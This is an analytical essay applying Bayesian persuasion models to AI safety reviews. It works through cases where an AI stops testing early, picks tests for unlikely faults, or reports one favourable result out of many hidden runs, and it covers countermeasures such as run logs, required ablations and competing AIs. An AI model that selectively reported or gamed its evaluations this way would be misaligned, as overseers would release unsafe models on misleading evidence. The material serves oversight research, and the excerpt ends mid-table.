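The human makes no mistake in any of these cases. When she releases at a lead of two, 93% of the models are safe, whether the AI stopped early, stopped late or followed a fixed plan. *Bayesian learning* (De Heide, 2021) separates three claims people make when they say Bayesian methods can handle optional stopping. The first is that the posterior does not depend on the stopping rule. The second is that posteriors stay calibrated, so hypotheses given a 93% probability are true 93% of the time. The third is about error rates. However long a series runs, the evidence has at most a one in nine chance of ever favouring a false hypothesis by a factor of nine, which is exactly how often an unsafe model reaches a lead of two here.

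A reader who relies on ordinary significance tests has no such guarantee. If someone tests at the 5% level at five equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the false alarm rate is about 14%, and with enough tests it approaches 100%. Unlike a Bayesian with the full log, that reader has to know the stopping rule.

The AI gains because evidence beyond the threshold is very valuable to her but worthless to it. At a lead of two, one more ablation would bring her back below 90% in 28% of cases and raise her expected payoff at that point from 0.31 to 0.54 by screening out unsafe models. The AI does not run it, so neither learns what it would have found. Brocas says in USC's *Too Much Information?* (2008), a press release on the article, that the aim is to reach a certain level of confidence "but stop once you reach that level".

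The AI's decision to stop gives her no further information, because the AI knows no more than she does about how the next ablation would turn out. A sender who withholds a finished result, by contrast, already knows what it shows. She would not gain by refusing to read the results, because in this model more information never lowers her expected payoff.

USC's release illustrates the idea with Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. A company that must publish all its studies may find no short-term side effects in early trials and choose not to run longer ones before the drug goes on sale. Five years after Vioxx's launch, a Merck-funded trial of the drug against colon polyps showed a higher risk of heart attacks. The example fits the model, but the release offers no evidence that Merck chose its trials to stay ignorant of long-term side effects. The example also shows that a sender who stays ignorant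 can be hurt when the truth emerges later, a risk the model leaves out.

An AI can follow the profitable rule without reasoning strategically. An agent told to keep running ablations until the evidence supports a release will do what the fourth row of the table describes, and so will a script that stops at the first passing score.

The human's calibration does depend on her knowing how the ablations are related. Suppose the second ablation disables nearly the same component as the first and always gives the same result. Two favourable results should leave her credence at 82%, but if she treats them as independent, she raises it to 93% and releases. This happens 55% of the time, and she loses 0.45 on average. A complete log of the results would not correct the error, because she would also need to understand the experiments well enough to see that the second added nothing. The next section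 covers the separate problem of runs that are missing from the log.

### When the human has other options

Brocas and Carrillo give their decision-maker three actions, which changes where the leader stops. Suppose the human shelves the model below 30%, releases it with restrictions between 30% and 90%, and releases it fully from 90%. A full release is worth 1 to the AI and a restricted one is worth y. Assume from here on that the ablations are fine enough for the AI to stop at exactly the belief it wants. Between 30% and 90% the AI always continues, since it can still get a restricted release by stopping if the belief drops to 30%. At 30%, continuing leads to a full release one time in three and to the model being shelved otherwise, so the AI stops if y is above 1/3.

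An AI that would settle for a restricted release is worse for the human than one that cares mainly about full release. It stops when her belief reaches 30% or 90%, with equal probability, and at both points she is indifferent between a restricted release and the alternative, so the series is worth nothing to her. An AI that cares mainly about full release keeps going after bad results, so she sometimes learns that a model is almost certainly unsafe and can shelve it. In Brocas and Carrillo's payoffs, where a restricted release always gives her 1, she gets 1.14 with this AI and would get 1.24 if she knew the truth.

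Having a test of her own helps her even if she never uses it. In the two-way decision, suppose she can pay 0.09 to find out for certain whether the model is safe. The test is worth buying whenever her belief that the model is safe is between 9% and 99%. If the AI stops at 90%, she buys the test and the AI loses its advantage, so it keeps experimenting until her belief reaches 99%. Under this strategy, she releases the model 60.6% of the time and her expected payoff is 0.55, compared with 0.51 if she bought the test at the outset. Brocas and Carrillo prove that the leader (here, the AI) keeps some advantage as long as the test costs anything, and that the advantage disappears as the cost goes to zero.

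Their decision-maker has to wait for the leader to finish, and she loses nothing by waiting. In *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2020), the receiver can act at any time, both sides lose utility for every moment of testing, and the sender cannot promise future tests. Under these conditions, persuasion can fail altogether. If the human expects the AI to stop at 90%, the series is worth nothing to her, so if reading the results takes her any effort, she will refuse the release at once. When she is this impatient, the AI does best with a quick attempt that gives her just enough evidence to approve, so she is right to expect no benefit from waiting.

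In other equilibria, she expects thorough testing. If the AI slackens, she waits instead of releasing the model, so the AI has to keep testing. Che and colleagues find that when the costs are small, equilibria range from close to the sender's best outcome to close to full revelation. Expectations can thus partly substitute for the commitment assumed in the standard model.

Their sender also chooses what kind of test to run at each moment. When the receiver is close to the threshold, the sender looks for conclusive bad news. Most of the time the test finds none, and her confidence rises slightly. When she is pessimistic and about to stop listening, the sender runs a test that will rarely give good news but would change her mind if it did. Each time the test fails, her confidence drops a little. For an AI that proposes ablations, the first approach would mean searching for a serious flaw that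 the model probably lacks.

### Choosing the question

An AI can persuade by choosing to test for unlikely faults, even when each test gives a perfect answer. Suppose a model is safe only if it lacks two independent faults. It lacks the first with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.65, so it is safe with probability 0.6175. The human's release threshold is 0.64, which corresponds to a gain of 1 from releasing a safe model and a loss of 16/9, about 1.78, from releasing an unsafe one, so she does not release the model without a test. There is time to test for one fault, and the AI chooses which.

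If the AI tests for the first fault, the model passes 95% of the time. The human's belief that the model is safe then rises to 0.65, just over her threshold, and she releases it. Her expected gain from releasing it is 0.65 − 1.78 × 0.35, or 0.028. Averaged over both outcomes, the test is worth 0.95 × 0.028, or about 0.03. If the AI tests for the second fault, she releases the model only 65% of the time, but her belief that it is safe is then 0.95. Her expected gain from each release is 0.95 − 1.78 × 0.05, or 0.861, so the test is worth 0.65 × 0.861, or about 0.56.

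| Question tested | Chance of release (AI's payoff) | Unsafe share of released models | Human's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | – | 0 |
| First fault | 95% | 35% | 0.03 |
| Second fault | 65% | 5% | 0.56 |
| Both | 62% | 0% | 0.62 |

The test for the second fault is worth about 21 times as much to her, but an AI that wants releases proposes the other test. No experiment could get the AI a release more than 96.5% of the time, so choosing between two accurate tests gives it nearly all the influence it could have. A reviewer who checked the proposed test's protocol would find no errors. The test never passes a model that has the fault it tests for, but it passes 87% of all unsafe models, because most of them have only the second fault.

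The AI could lose its advantage in two ways. If the human's threshold were 0.66, a clean result on the first fault would no longer persuade her, and the AI would have to propose the second test. And if there is time for more work after the first test, she should insist on it, because at a belief of 0.65, learning about the second fault is worth 0.62 to her. Choosing the question is powerful only if the AI also controls when to stop, or if the budget runs out.

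Both remedies require her to know which fault is the likely one, and a long list of clean results can obscure this. Suppose there are nine rare faults, each absent from 99% of models, and one common fault, absent from 65%. The human starts out 59% confident that the model has none of the ten. The nine tests for the rare faults all come back clean 91% of the time, and that result should raise her confidence only to 65%. Someone who counted clean results would be far more confident. An AI rewarded for each test the model passes would choose the same nine tests, even if it had no view about whether anyone should release the model.

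Alonso and Câmara give two examples of the same choice outside AI. A pharmaceutical company decides which animal tests to perform first, and the results influence whether the regulator allows human trials. A news channel picks the questions for an electoral debate. Alonso and Câmara also observe that choosing the timing of a decision, as Brocas and Carrillo's leader does, is a way of choosing what information the decision-maker has.

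### When someone else fixes part of the plan

A laboratory can take back some control by requiring a test of its own. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials* (Su, Subramanian and Schoenebeck, 2021) analyses trials in which the sender designs some phases and outsiders have fixed the others. In the main example, a start-up chooses its demonstrations but has to go through a venture capital firm's screening. Everyone knows the fixed phases in advance, the sender commits to its own designs before anything runs, and the receiver sees every result.

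How much a fixed phase restrains the sender depends on when it comes. With the earlier prior of 60% and threshold of 90%, suppose the laboratory requires one of the 75% ablations and the AI designs one other test freely. If the ablation comes first, the AI loses nothing. A favourable result raises the human's belief to 82%, and the AI's test then leads her to release 91% of the time. An unfavourable result lowers her belief to 33%, and the AI's test still leads her to release 37% of the time. Overall, she releases two-thirds of the time and gains nothing, the same as without the required ablation.

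If the ablation comes last, it may lower her belief that a model is safe from 90% after the AI's test to 75%. The AI could rely on a favourable ablation, but she would then release at most 50% of the time. It does better to make its own test strict enough to raise her belief to 96.4%, so that even an unfavourable ablation leaves it at 90%. Only one unsafe model in 18 passes such a test. She releases 62% of the time, and her expected payoff is 0.40, two-thirds of what full knowledge would give her. Requiring the ablation gives her this payoff by making the AI choose a stricter test, even though the ablation's result never changes her decision.

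Su and colleagues find a similar loss of power when the final test depends on the first result. In their numerical case the receiver's threshold is 50%. After one result, he sees a test that good cases pass 80% of the time and bad ones 20%. After the other, the rates are 70% and 30%. If the prior probability that the case is good is 30%, an unconstrained sender could get its way 60% of the time, but here its best design succeeds about 46% of the time. In the standard solution an unfavourable result proves that the case is bad, but here the sender's worse result leaves the receiver at 20%, just high enough for a pass on the stronger test to bring him to 50%. The better result leaves him at 70%, so even a fail on the weaker test only lowers him to 50%.

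The restraint disappears if any result of the sender's test leads to an uninformative final phase. Su and colleagues prove that the sender then does as well as with no fixed phase at all. It designs its test so that this result leaves the receiver exactly at the threshold and the other reveals a bad case with certainty, so the real final test cannot change the receiver's belief. A laboratory leaves this gap open if it repeats tests only on models that failed the AI's evaluation, or if it lets the AI's protocol include a finding of "low concern, no follow-up needed". To keep the 0.40, the laboratory has to run its ablation after every result and prevent the AI from adding another test afterwards.

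## Many private runs and one reported result

In the previous section, the human could read every result in a shared log. Suppose now that there is no log. An AI runs a safety test as often as its time and computing budget allow, looks at all the results and reports one of them to the human. The reported result and its protocol are genuine, but the human does not know how many other runs there were.

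Commitment rules out running many experiments in private and reporting only one. In Kamenica's review, even a sender who may withhold findings must choose publicly how much to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) lets the sender make that choice privately, and the only remaining rule is that the sender cannot forge a result.

### What the human sees

In this model, the number of experiments the AI can run is random but always at least one, and only the AI learns it. The AI then designs that many experiments however it likes, knowing no more than the human about whether the system being tested is safe. The results are independent given whether the system is safe. The AI sees all of them and can show the human any selection, or none, with the design that produced each result shown. The human sees only that selection, but she knows how likely each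 number of experiments was and that the AI chooses which results to show.

Arieli and Stewart prove that the AI can still get its full-commitment payoff in equilibrium if the human has a *punishing action*. This is an action that she could reasonably take under some belief, and the AI must consider every action that the commitment solution leads to at least as good in every state. If the AI wants the model released in every state, holding it back is a punishing action.

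The human releases the model only if it passes the test she expects. She takes the punishing action of holding it back after anything else, including silence or a pass on an easier test, so the AI gains nothing by showing her a different result. The AI also cannot do better than it would under commitment, because her posteriors must average to the prior however the evidence reaches her.

### A pass that looks like 83% and is worth 75%

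Arieli and Stewart illustrate the theorem with a customer who decides whether to adopt a product. Here, the product is a model and adoption is a release. The model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The human gains 1 from releasing a safe model and loses 3 from releasing an unsafe one, so her release threshold is 75%. With a single public run, the AI's best test passes every safe model and a third of unsafe ones, so she releases two-thirds of the time.

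The number of runs can instead be random, with probability r after each run that the AI has no more (a geometric distribution). With r = 1/2, the AI has two runs on average. In equilibrium it uses a test that safe models always pass and unsafe ones pass with probability r/(r + 2), which is 1/5 when r = 1/2. It repeats this test as often as it can, then reports a pass if any run passed and a fail otherwise.

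| Runs available | How often | Chance that an unsafe model gets at least one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 25% | 36% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 49% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 59% |
| 5 or more | 6.25% | 73% |
| Weighted average | | 33% |

The human knows that the AI may have picked this pass out of several results, and that when a model is unsafe, the AI has a pass to report one time in three. The pass therefore raises her belief that the model is safe to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3), or 75%, and she releases it. If she knew there had been only one run, the pass would raise her belief to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%. Over all cases, she releases the model two-thirds of the time, the same as under commitment.

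The AI needs a stricter test than in the one-run case because selection weakens whatever test it uses. If it used the test with a false-pass rate of one in three, an unsafe model would get at least one pass half the time. A reported pass would then raise her belief only to 67%, and she would refuse. So the AI starts from a test strict enough that selection brings the overall rate back up to what she will tolerate. If u is the false-pass rate of a single run and u* is the highest overall rate she will accept, the AI chooses u so that

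average of (1 − u)^k over the possible numbers of runs k = 1 − u*

The left side is the chance that an unsafe model fails every run. With ten runs on average instead of two, u, the false-pass rate per run, drops from 20% to 4.8%. A pass at that lower rate would imply a 95% chance that the model is safe if the AI had run the test only once, but the chance is still 75% because the AI can run it several times and report one result. In the running example, with a prior of 60%, a threshold of 90% and two runs on average, the false-pass rate per run falls from 1/6 to 1/11. A pass would imply a 94% chance of safety if it came from a single run, but the actual chance is 90%. The human's expected payoff is 0, as it was when the AI had to report everything.

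When an AI chooses which run to report, a result can even be evidence for the opposite of what it would suggest on its own. This case restates another of Arieli and Stewart's examples. Suppose a model has one of two equally likely flaws, A or B. People apply a light patch for whichever flaw they think likelier, and rebuild part of the model if they are more than two-thirds sure. The AI wants the right patch and no rebuild, and everyone knows it has exactly three runs. It uses one run to find out which flaw is present and keeps the answer to itself. It uses the other two on a test that answers "A" or "B" and is right only 42% of the time, whichever flaw is present. The AI then shows a correct result if it has one, which happens two-thirds of the time. People who see "B" are right to think B two-thirds likely, although a "B" from a single run would be weak evidence for A.

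### A human who believes there was one run

The human breaks even in these examples because she knows how many runs to expect. Suppose instead that she believes the AI ran the one-in-three test once, when it actually ran it ten times. The chance that an unsafe model fails all ten runs is (2/3)^10, or 1.7%, so the AI has at least one pass to report for 98% of unsafe models. She sees a genuine pass, calculates a 75% chance that the model is safe, and releases it.

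| Runs behind the report | Unsafe models with a pass to show | Safe share of released models | Human's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 75% | 0 |
| 2 | 56% | 64% | −0.33 |
| 3 | 70% | 59% | −0.56 |
| 5 | 87% | 54% | −0.80 |
| 10 | 98% | 50% | −0.97 |

She would lose 1 on average if she released every model without a test, so after ten hidden runs the test barely helps her. A smaller mistake also leads to a large loss. If she allows for an average of two runs and the AI averages ten, unsafe models pass the one-in-five test 71% of the time instead of 33%, and she loses 0.57.

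Repeating a test helps her when she sees all the results. Three passes out of three on test B raised her belief that the model is safe from 60% to 92%. If the AI runs test B three times and shows her one pass, her belief should rise only to 63%, because an unsafe model gets at least one pass seven times in eight.

This arithmetic assumes that the same model can get different results on different runs. If a test doesn't cover a certain flaw, it will miss that flaw every time, so the AI gains nothing by repeating it. Extra runs help the AI when the result depends on sampled outputs, the choice of prompts or graders, or the random seed for a training run (a later section describes seed selection by Anthropic's automated alignment researchers). A simple script that retries a failed test and saves only the last output produces the same report.

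### When private runs hurt the AI

The theorem requires that the AI can always run an experiment. If it sometimes cannot, the human cannot distinguish an AI with nothing to report from one that is hiding failed results. She has to refuse release when the AI reports nothing, or every AI with a failed result would stay silent. Some safe models then go unreleased because the AI could not test them. Arieli and Stewart show that an AI whose payoff does not depend on the state keeps its full-commitment payoff only if, in every state, the chance of having no run is no greater than the chance that the commitment solution leads to the AI's least preferred outcome.

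In the product example, the commitment solution releases every safe model, so even a tiny chance that the AI can't run an experiment breaks the condition. The loss is modest, though. If the AI can't run one a tenth of the time, the release rate falls from 67% to 60% at best. In the previous section's three-way decision, an AI that would settle for a restricted release left the human either 30% or 90% confident that the model was safe, and a quarter of safe models got only the restricted release. If the human also chooses a restricted release when the AI reports nothing, the AI can be unable to test up to a quarter of the time without losing anything.

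The theorem can also fail when there is no punishing action. Suppose the AI gets 1 if the human holds a model back, 1.7 if she releases an unsafe one and 0.7 if she releases a safe one, so it prefers whichever decision is wrong. The prior is 50% and her threshold is two-thirds. Under commitment, the AI's best test gives it 1.025 on average. Now suppose it has either one or two private runs, with equal probability. With a second run, it can find out whether the model is safe and, if so, say nothing, so that she holds the model back and the AI gets 1 instead of 0.7. If she still responded as the commitment solution requires, the AI would average at least 1.075, which is more than any experiment can give it. She therefore cannot respond that way in equilibrium, and the AI gets less than 1.025.

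*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026; first circulated in 2025) finds a wider set of cases in which the sender can't get the full-commitment payoff. The sender first runs a public test and can then run more tests in private, showing only the results it likes. The receiver doesn't know how many extra tests the sender can run, and she must assign zero probability to any state that a result rules out. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem doesn't include this last requirement, so their receiver may refuse a model even after an unexpected report proves it safe.

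The difference matters when some outcome is better for the AI than the one its best test would secure. In an example from Dai and colleagues, adapted here to a model release, the human holds the model back if her belief that it is safe is below one-third, gives it a limited release if her belief is between one-third and two-thirds, and gives it a full release above that. These outcomes are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the AI. Suppose her prior belief is 25%. A pass on the AI's best public test raises her belief to exactly one-third, which is enough for a limited release. The model passes 75% of the time, so the AI's expected payoff is 1.5.

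Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI has one hidden run left. After a pass, it would use that run on a fully revealing test and show the result only if the model turned out to be safe, to earn a full release. The human knows this, so when nothing follows the pass, her belief that the model is safe drops from 33% to 20%, and she holds it back. She does so even when the AI had no run left, because she suspects it of hiding bad news. Under the formula that Dai and colleagues derive for such cases, the AI can get at most 1.31 in equilibrium. Revealing everything would give it 0.75, so it keeps three-quarters of what commitment would add to that.

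Dai and colleagues call a belief *credible* if the sender could not gain by proving any of the states that the belief leaves open. When the actions and states have a natural order, as they do here, the sender can reach its full-commitment payoff for every possible distribution of hidden runs only if its best test leads only to credible beliefs. That condition holds in a yes-or-no release decision. After a pass the AI already has its best outcome, and after a fail the model is certainly unsafe, so the AI would gain nothing by proving the state. Under both papers' results, hidden runs need not lower the AI's payoff in the running example. In a revised version of their paper, Arieli and Stewart also require the receiver to accept proof, and their result still holds under a condition equivalent to credibility when the sender's payoff does not depend on the state.

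The AI is worse off in the three-outcome case only because the human is unsure how many runs it had available. If she knows that it can run exactly five extra tests, the AI can use any it doesn't need on meaningless tests and show her all five results, which proves it has hidden nothing. Dai and colleagues show that the AI then gets its full-commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

They also find an equilibrium that is much better for the human, which exists whenever she thinks the number of hidden runs could be arbitrarily large, as in the geometric case above. She treats any result that leaves room for danger as a sign of danger, because she reasons that an AI with another run would have used it to prove the model safe. The AI's best response is to reveal the state at once, which would give her 0.6 instead of 0 in the running example. The theory does not determine which equilibrium people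 and an AI would reach, and the better one requires a fully revealing test to be available.

### When each run has a price

In these models, the AI has a limited number of runs, and using them doesn't reduce its payoff. Older work on private experimentation often gives the sender as many runs as it likes but reduces its payoff for each one, which helps the receiver.

Suppose each run lowers the AI's payoff by 1% of the value it gets from a release. After a fail, it will run the test again if the chance of a pass is above 1%. The human should therefore trust only tests with a false-pass rate of 1% or less, because with any laxer test, an AI with an unsafe model would keep rerunning the test until the model passed. The AI runs one such test and stops if the model fails. In the running example, the human's expected payoff is then 0.56, close to the 0.6 from full revelation.

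This is a simplified version of a mechanism in *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017). In equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both sides, persuasion succeeds less often when experimentation is private than when it is public, and the receiver gets better information. Herresthal (2020) explains in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* that Felgenhauer and Loerke's sender runs a single test, informative enough for the receiver to believe that the sender would stop after a bad result. The receiver's decisions also improve as the sender's stakes rise. In the example, an AI that valued a release ten times as much would have to offer a test with a false-pass rate of 0.1%.

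If the AI cannot adjust its test, the human can ask for more passes. With a false-pass rate of one in three, an unsafe model needs three runs per pass on average and a safe one needs one. If each run again costs 1% of the release's value, 34 passes would cost an AI with a safe model about a third of that value and an AI with an unsafe model slightly more than all of it. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic private experimentation*, find that a sender who hides unfavourable signals can still persuade by showing enough favourable ones, provided the signals are accurate enough. If he can show only a limited number, persuasion becomes impossible when his stakes are too high. A report with room for only one headline score has such a limit.

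In Henry's 2009 model, which Herresthal summarises, a sender decides in advance how much costly research to do. When the receiver can't see that decision, the sender does more research so that he has more results to choose from. But the receiver can work out how much he would have done and counts every missing result as unfavourable, so she infers everything he found.

A run may take an AI very little effort compared with what it gains from a release. By Felgenhauer and Loerke's reasoning, the human should then demand stricter tests. If she doesn't realise how easy runs are, the table above applies, and easier runs make her losses worse.

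### What a complete log would change

A complete log records the design and result of every run, reported or not. Its value depends on what the human would have believed without it. In the product example, a human who assumed there was only one run lost 0.97 on average when there were ten. With a log, she would see the other nine results, and because safe models never fail that test, a single fail would show her that the model was unsafe. An AI that expected her to read the log would go back to running the one-in-three test once, and she would break even. A human who already allowed for selection broke even without the log, so it doesn't help her here. The log makes the hidden series open, like the one in the previous section, but the AI still chooses the tests and when to stop.

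Herresthal shows that a log can even leave the human worse off. In her setup, the sender also dislikes bad approvals, but less than the receiver does. Suppose the AI gains 1 from releasing a safe model and loses 1 from releasing an unsafe one, so it favours release when the probability that the model is safe is above 50%. The human has the payoffs of the running example and is already 93% confident that the model is safe. The AI has time to run three of the 75% ablations from the previous section.

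With a complete log, the AI runs none of the three experiments. The human would release the model without new results, and unfavourable results could lower her belief to 82% or 60%, where she would refuse and the AI would still want a release. Without a log, the AI runs all three privately and drops its request only if all three are unfavourable, which lowers its belief to 33%. Otherwise it shows her one favourable result. If she knows it ran three, she infers only that at least one was favourable. Her belief is then 96%, so she releases the model. Both the human and the AI do better without the log.

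| Rule | Ablations run | Human's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log, AI decides how many to run | 0 | 0.31 |
| No log, AI decides how many to run | 3 | 0.56 |
| Complete log, three ablations required | 3 | 0.69 |

A laboratory that introduces a log should therefore also set a minimum number of runs.

Reading a log takes effort too. In Felgenhauer (2017), *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification*, the receiver must spend effort to check the design of the experiment behind a result. Communication then breaks down when experiments are public and the sender may choose any design, but persuasion is possible when experiments are private. The running example suggests why. The AI's best public test leaves the human with an expected payoff of 0, so she has no reason to check the protocol. If she doesn't check, the AI can use a test that every model passes, and she has to ignore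 the result. Private runs force the AI to offer stronger evidence, which can make checking worth the effort.

The system that starts the jobs should keep the log of runs, including those the AI broke off, because an AI that keeps its own log can omit a run from it as easily as from the report. A duty to report is not enough without enforcement. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, whom Dai and colleagues cite, examined 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors had a legal duty to submit results, and found that only 41% met the one-year deadline. A log of runs also doesn't show which of several analyses of the same run the AI chose to report, a problem for pre-registration that a later section discusses for AI agents.

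A fixed computing budget can also help reveal unreported runs. If the laboratory gives the AI enough computing time for exactly ten runs and asks for ten results, it can tell when one is missing without having watched any of the runs.

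## How much a human can learn from one misaligned AI, and from several

So far the human has had to decide only whether a model is safe. A real safety review covers several questions, such as whether the model refuses dangerous requests, admits its mistakes, and behaves the same when nobody is watching. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a mathematical model that fits this situation. The state is a string of n bits, which can stand for n safety properties, each present (1) or absent (0). The human scores a point for every property she judges correctly. The AI scores a point for every property she judges present, whether or not it is.

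The human judges a property to be present if she thinks it is at least 50% likely, so a tie again favors the AI. The AI sees the whole string, but it first commits to a rule for what it will report in each case, and the human knows the rule. This rule serves as the experiment here.

### Two independent properties

Suppose two independent properties are each present with probability 0.3. Without a report, the human judges both absent. She is right about each 70% of the time, so her expected score is 1.4 out of 2, and the AI's is 0.

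The AI does best by treating each property separately and using the prosecutor's solution from the courtroom example, where the prior was also 30%. It reports a property whenever it is present, and three-sevenths of the time when it is absent. The human therefore judges each property present 60% of the time, and she is still right 70% of the time. The AI's expected score rises from 0 to 1.2, while hers stays at 1.4.

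The human learns something from the report, but nothing that lets her make a better decision. A report of "absent" is always true, but she would have judged the property absent anyway. A report of "present" leaves her 50% confident that the property is present, so both judgements have the same expected value. Yachbes and Tardos prove that this holds for any number of independent properties, whatever their priors.

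### A ceiling on what the human gains

When properties are correlated, the human can sometimes do better. Let R0 be her expected score from the prior alone. Yachbes and Tardos show that when the AI uses a rule that is optimal for itself, her expected score is at most

(n + R0) / 2

This upper bound is halfway between R0 and a perfect score of n, so the AI's report can remove at most half of the errors she would otherwise expect to make. In the example above, the bound is 1.7 and she gets 1.4.

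The proof starts by adding the two scores. If a property is absent, exactly one side gets a point, the human if she judges it absent and the AI if she judges it present. If the property is present, both score when she judges it present and neither does when she judges it absent. Over all n properties, the two expected scores add up to at most n + P, where P is the expected number of properties present, so the more the AI can secure for itself, the lower the maximum she can expect to score.

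The following rule always secures the AI a decent score. The AI draws a second, imaginary system from the prior and reports the real and imaginary systems as a pair, without revealing which is which. Each is then equally likely to be the real one. If at least one of the two has a certain property, the human thinks it at least 50% likely that the real system has it, and judges it present. The human therefore judges a property with prior p present with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or 51% when p is 0.3.

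No rule could get her to judge that property present more often than 2p (or 100%, if 2p is higher), because at least half of those judgements must be correct. The pair rule always achieves a rate at least halfway from p to that maximum. If M is the sum of the maximum rates, the AI's best rule must give the AI at least (M + P)/2. Subtracting this from n + P shows that the human gets at most (n + R0)/2, because R0 equals n + P − M.

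Guessing from the prior gets each property right at least half the time, so R0 is at least n/2 and the ceiling is at most 3/2 times R0. No case reaches that ratio, because it would require every property to have a prior of 50%, and the AI would then get a perfect score by reporting nothing.

### How correlation helps her

Correlation can help the human because a report that makes one property look likely may also reveal that another is absent. Suppose a quarter of systems have all five of five properties, and the rest have exactly one of the first three, with the three equally common. Without a report, the human thinks each of the first three is 50% likely and each of the last two 25% likely. She judges the first three present and the last two absent, and expects a score of 3. The AI also gets 3.

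To get the last two properties accepted, the AI must report them for a group in which at least half of the systems are fully sound. Out of 100 systems, under its best rule, the AI reports "all five" for the 25 sound ones and 25 of the others. For each of the remaining 50, it names two of the first three properties, only one of which the system has. The AI scores 5 in half the cases and 2 in the other half, an average of 3.5. The human scores 3 on average when the report is "all five". She scores 4 when it names two properties, because she knows that the other three are absent. Her average therefore also rises to 3.5. Every rule that is optimal for the AI here gives her this gain.

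Yachbes and Tardos give a more extreme case with six properties, in which only six of the 64 possible combinations occur. Five of the properties have a prior of 50% and the other 40%, so R0 is 3.1. They prove that no rule gives the AI more than 5, and construct one that gives the AI 5 and the human 3.9. The ratio of 3.9 to R0 is 39/31, or about 1.26, so a general limit of 5/4 would be too low. The best general limit therefore lies between 39/31 and 3/2, and they leave finding it as an open problem.

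In this case the AI also scores 5 if it reports nothing, since the human then judges the five even-odds properties present. Her score would then be 3.1, the same as from the prior alone. She gets 3.9 if the AI, which is indifferent between several rules, happens to pick the one that is best for her. The formula likewise gives the most she can gain, and she may gain nothing. She is guaranteed only R0, because she can always ignore the report. Even that guarantee requires her to have a correct prior and to understand the AI's rule correctly; earlier sections showed how much she can lose otherwise.

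If the properties are nearly independent, the upper bound is close to the lower bound. Suppose every combination of properties is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be if the properties were independent with the same priors. Then her gain over R0 is at most ηn. With ten properties and η = 0.05, an optimal report from the AI gains her at most half a point.

### Three assumptions behind the ceiling

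The AI in this model knows everything about the system, which is more than any evaluation reveals today. Suppose it has only an imperfect test for a property with a prior of 30%. The test raises the probability to 60% a quarter of the time and lowers it to 20% otherwise. The AI can then get the human to judge the property present a third of the time, compared with 60% when it knew the truth. She is still right 70% of the time, so the AI's ignorance doesn't reduce her accuracy here. But the proof of the ceiling no longer works as it stands, because a pair of systems that the AI is unsure about may leave every property below 50%. Yachbes and Tardos list a partly informed sender among extensions still to be done.

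The AI's commitment to its reporting rule matters only where the human can gain from the report. With two independent properties she gained nothing, so she would lose nothing if the AI broke its rule. In the five-property example, an AI that could change its report after seeing the state would claim all five properties for every system. The report would then give her no information, and her score would fall from 3.5 back to 3.

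The additive scoring is the hardest assumption to reconcile with a release decision. It treats a wrong "present" and a wrong "absent" as equally bad, whereas the human in the running example loses nine times as much from releasing an unsafe model as she gains from releasing a safe one. The pair rule leaves some properties at exactly 50%, which is too low to persuade anyone who demands 90%. A release may also require every property. Suppose she gains as much from a right release as she loses from a wrong one, so she releases a system only if it probably has all five properties. The report "all five" brings that probability to 50%, where she breaks even. Her extra half point came from learning which faults the other systems had, and she wasn't going to release those systems anyway. Yachbes and Tardos suggest studying payoffs with diminishing returns to each further correct judgement, but a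 release that needs every property has increasing returns.

### When a second AI reveals more

With only one sender, the human depends on what that sender finds useful to reveal. A natural remedy is to ask several AIs. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) study senders who start out knowing no more than the receiver and choose what information to produce. They find that the effect of competition is "ambiguous in general". Competing senders are guaranteed never to reveal less than they would if they colluded, whatever their preferences, if and only if each sender can add evidence to reach any outcome that is more informative, regardless of what the others do.

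In the running example, one AI wants models released and offers the test that one in six unsafe models pass. Suppose a second AI wants models held back, and each AI can attach a follow-up test to any result. The second AI will follow every pass with a fully revealing test, because 10% of the passing models are unsafe and it gains when the human finds them. If a result left the human's belief that a model is safe between 0% and her 90% threshold, the first AI would add a test to get some of those models released. The only outcome that neither AI wants to change is one that leaves no doubt about any model. The human's expected payoff then rises from 0 to 0.6, although neither AI cares whether the model is safe.

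If both AIs want releases, adding the second leaves the human's payoff at 0, because the one-in-six test is as good for the second AI as for the first.

Competition can also reveal less than collusion when the AIs cannot add evidence freely. Suppose both AIs want a release, but one holds the test questions and the other holds the only answer key, so neither can produce evidence alone. If each expects the other to do nothing, both do nothing and the human releases no models. A single AI holding both the questions and the key would have offered her a test.

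AI systems can also compete to have their own proposals chosen, as when several each recommend their own safety method to a laboratory that will adopt one. Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, analyse identical senders who disclose evidence about the quality of their own proposals. Each sender discloses more as the number of senders grows, and approaches full disclosure as that number goes to infinity.

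### Differently misaligned AIs

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, look for a guarantee based on what the AIs want rather than on what evidence they can add. In their model, each AI commits to a way of answering questions, and a human who knows these policies talks to all the AIs and then acts. Their condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' payoffs, plus a constant, is within a small error ε of the human's payoff in every situation. Apart from the constant, this means her payoff is close to the *convex hull* of theirs, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The condition can hold even if no single AI is close to aligned.

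The paper illustrates the condition with a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Suppose drug A is right for 40% of patients and drug B for the other 60%. The doctor gets 1 for prescribing the right drug. Each company's AI also gets 1 when she prescribes the right drug, plus 2 when she prescribes its own company's drug. Both AIs are badly misaligned, since each gets more when its own drug goes to the wrong patient (2) than when the rival drug goes to the right one (1). But the doctor always prescribes one of the two drugs, so the average of the AIs' payoffs is her own payoff plus 1, and the condition holds exactly.

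| What the doctor learns | Right drug | Payoff of A's AI | Payoff of B's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
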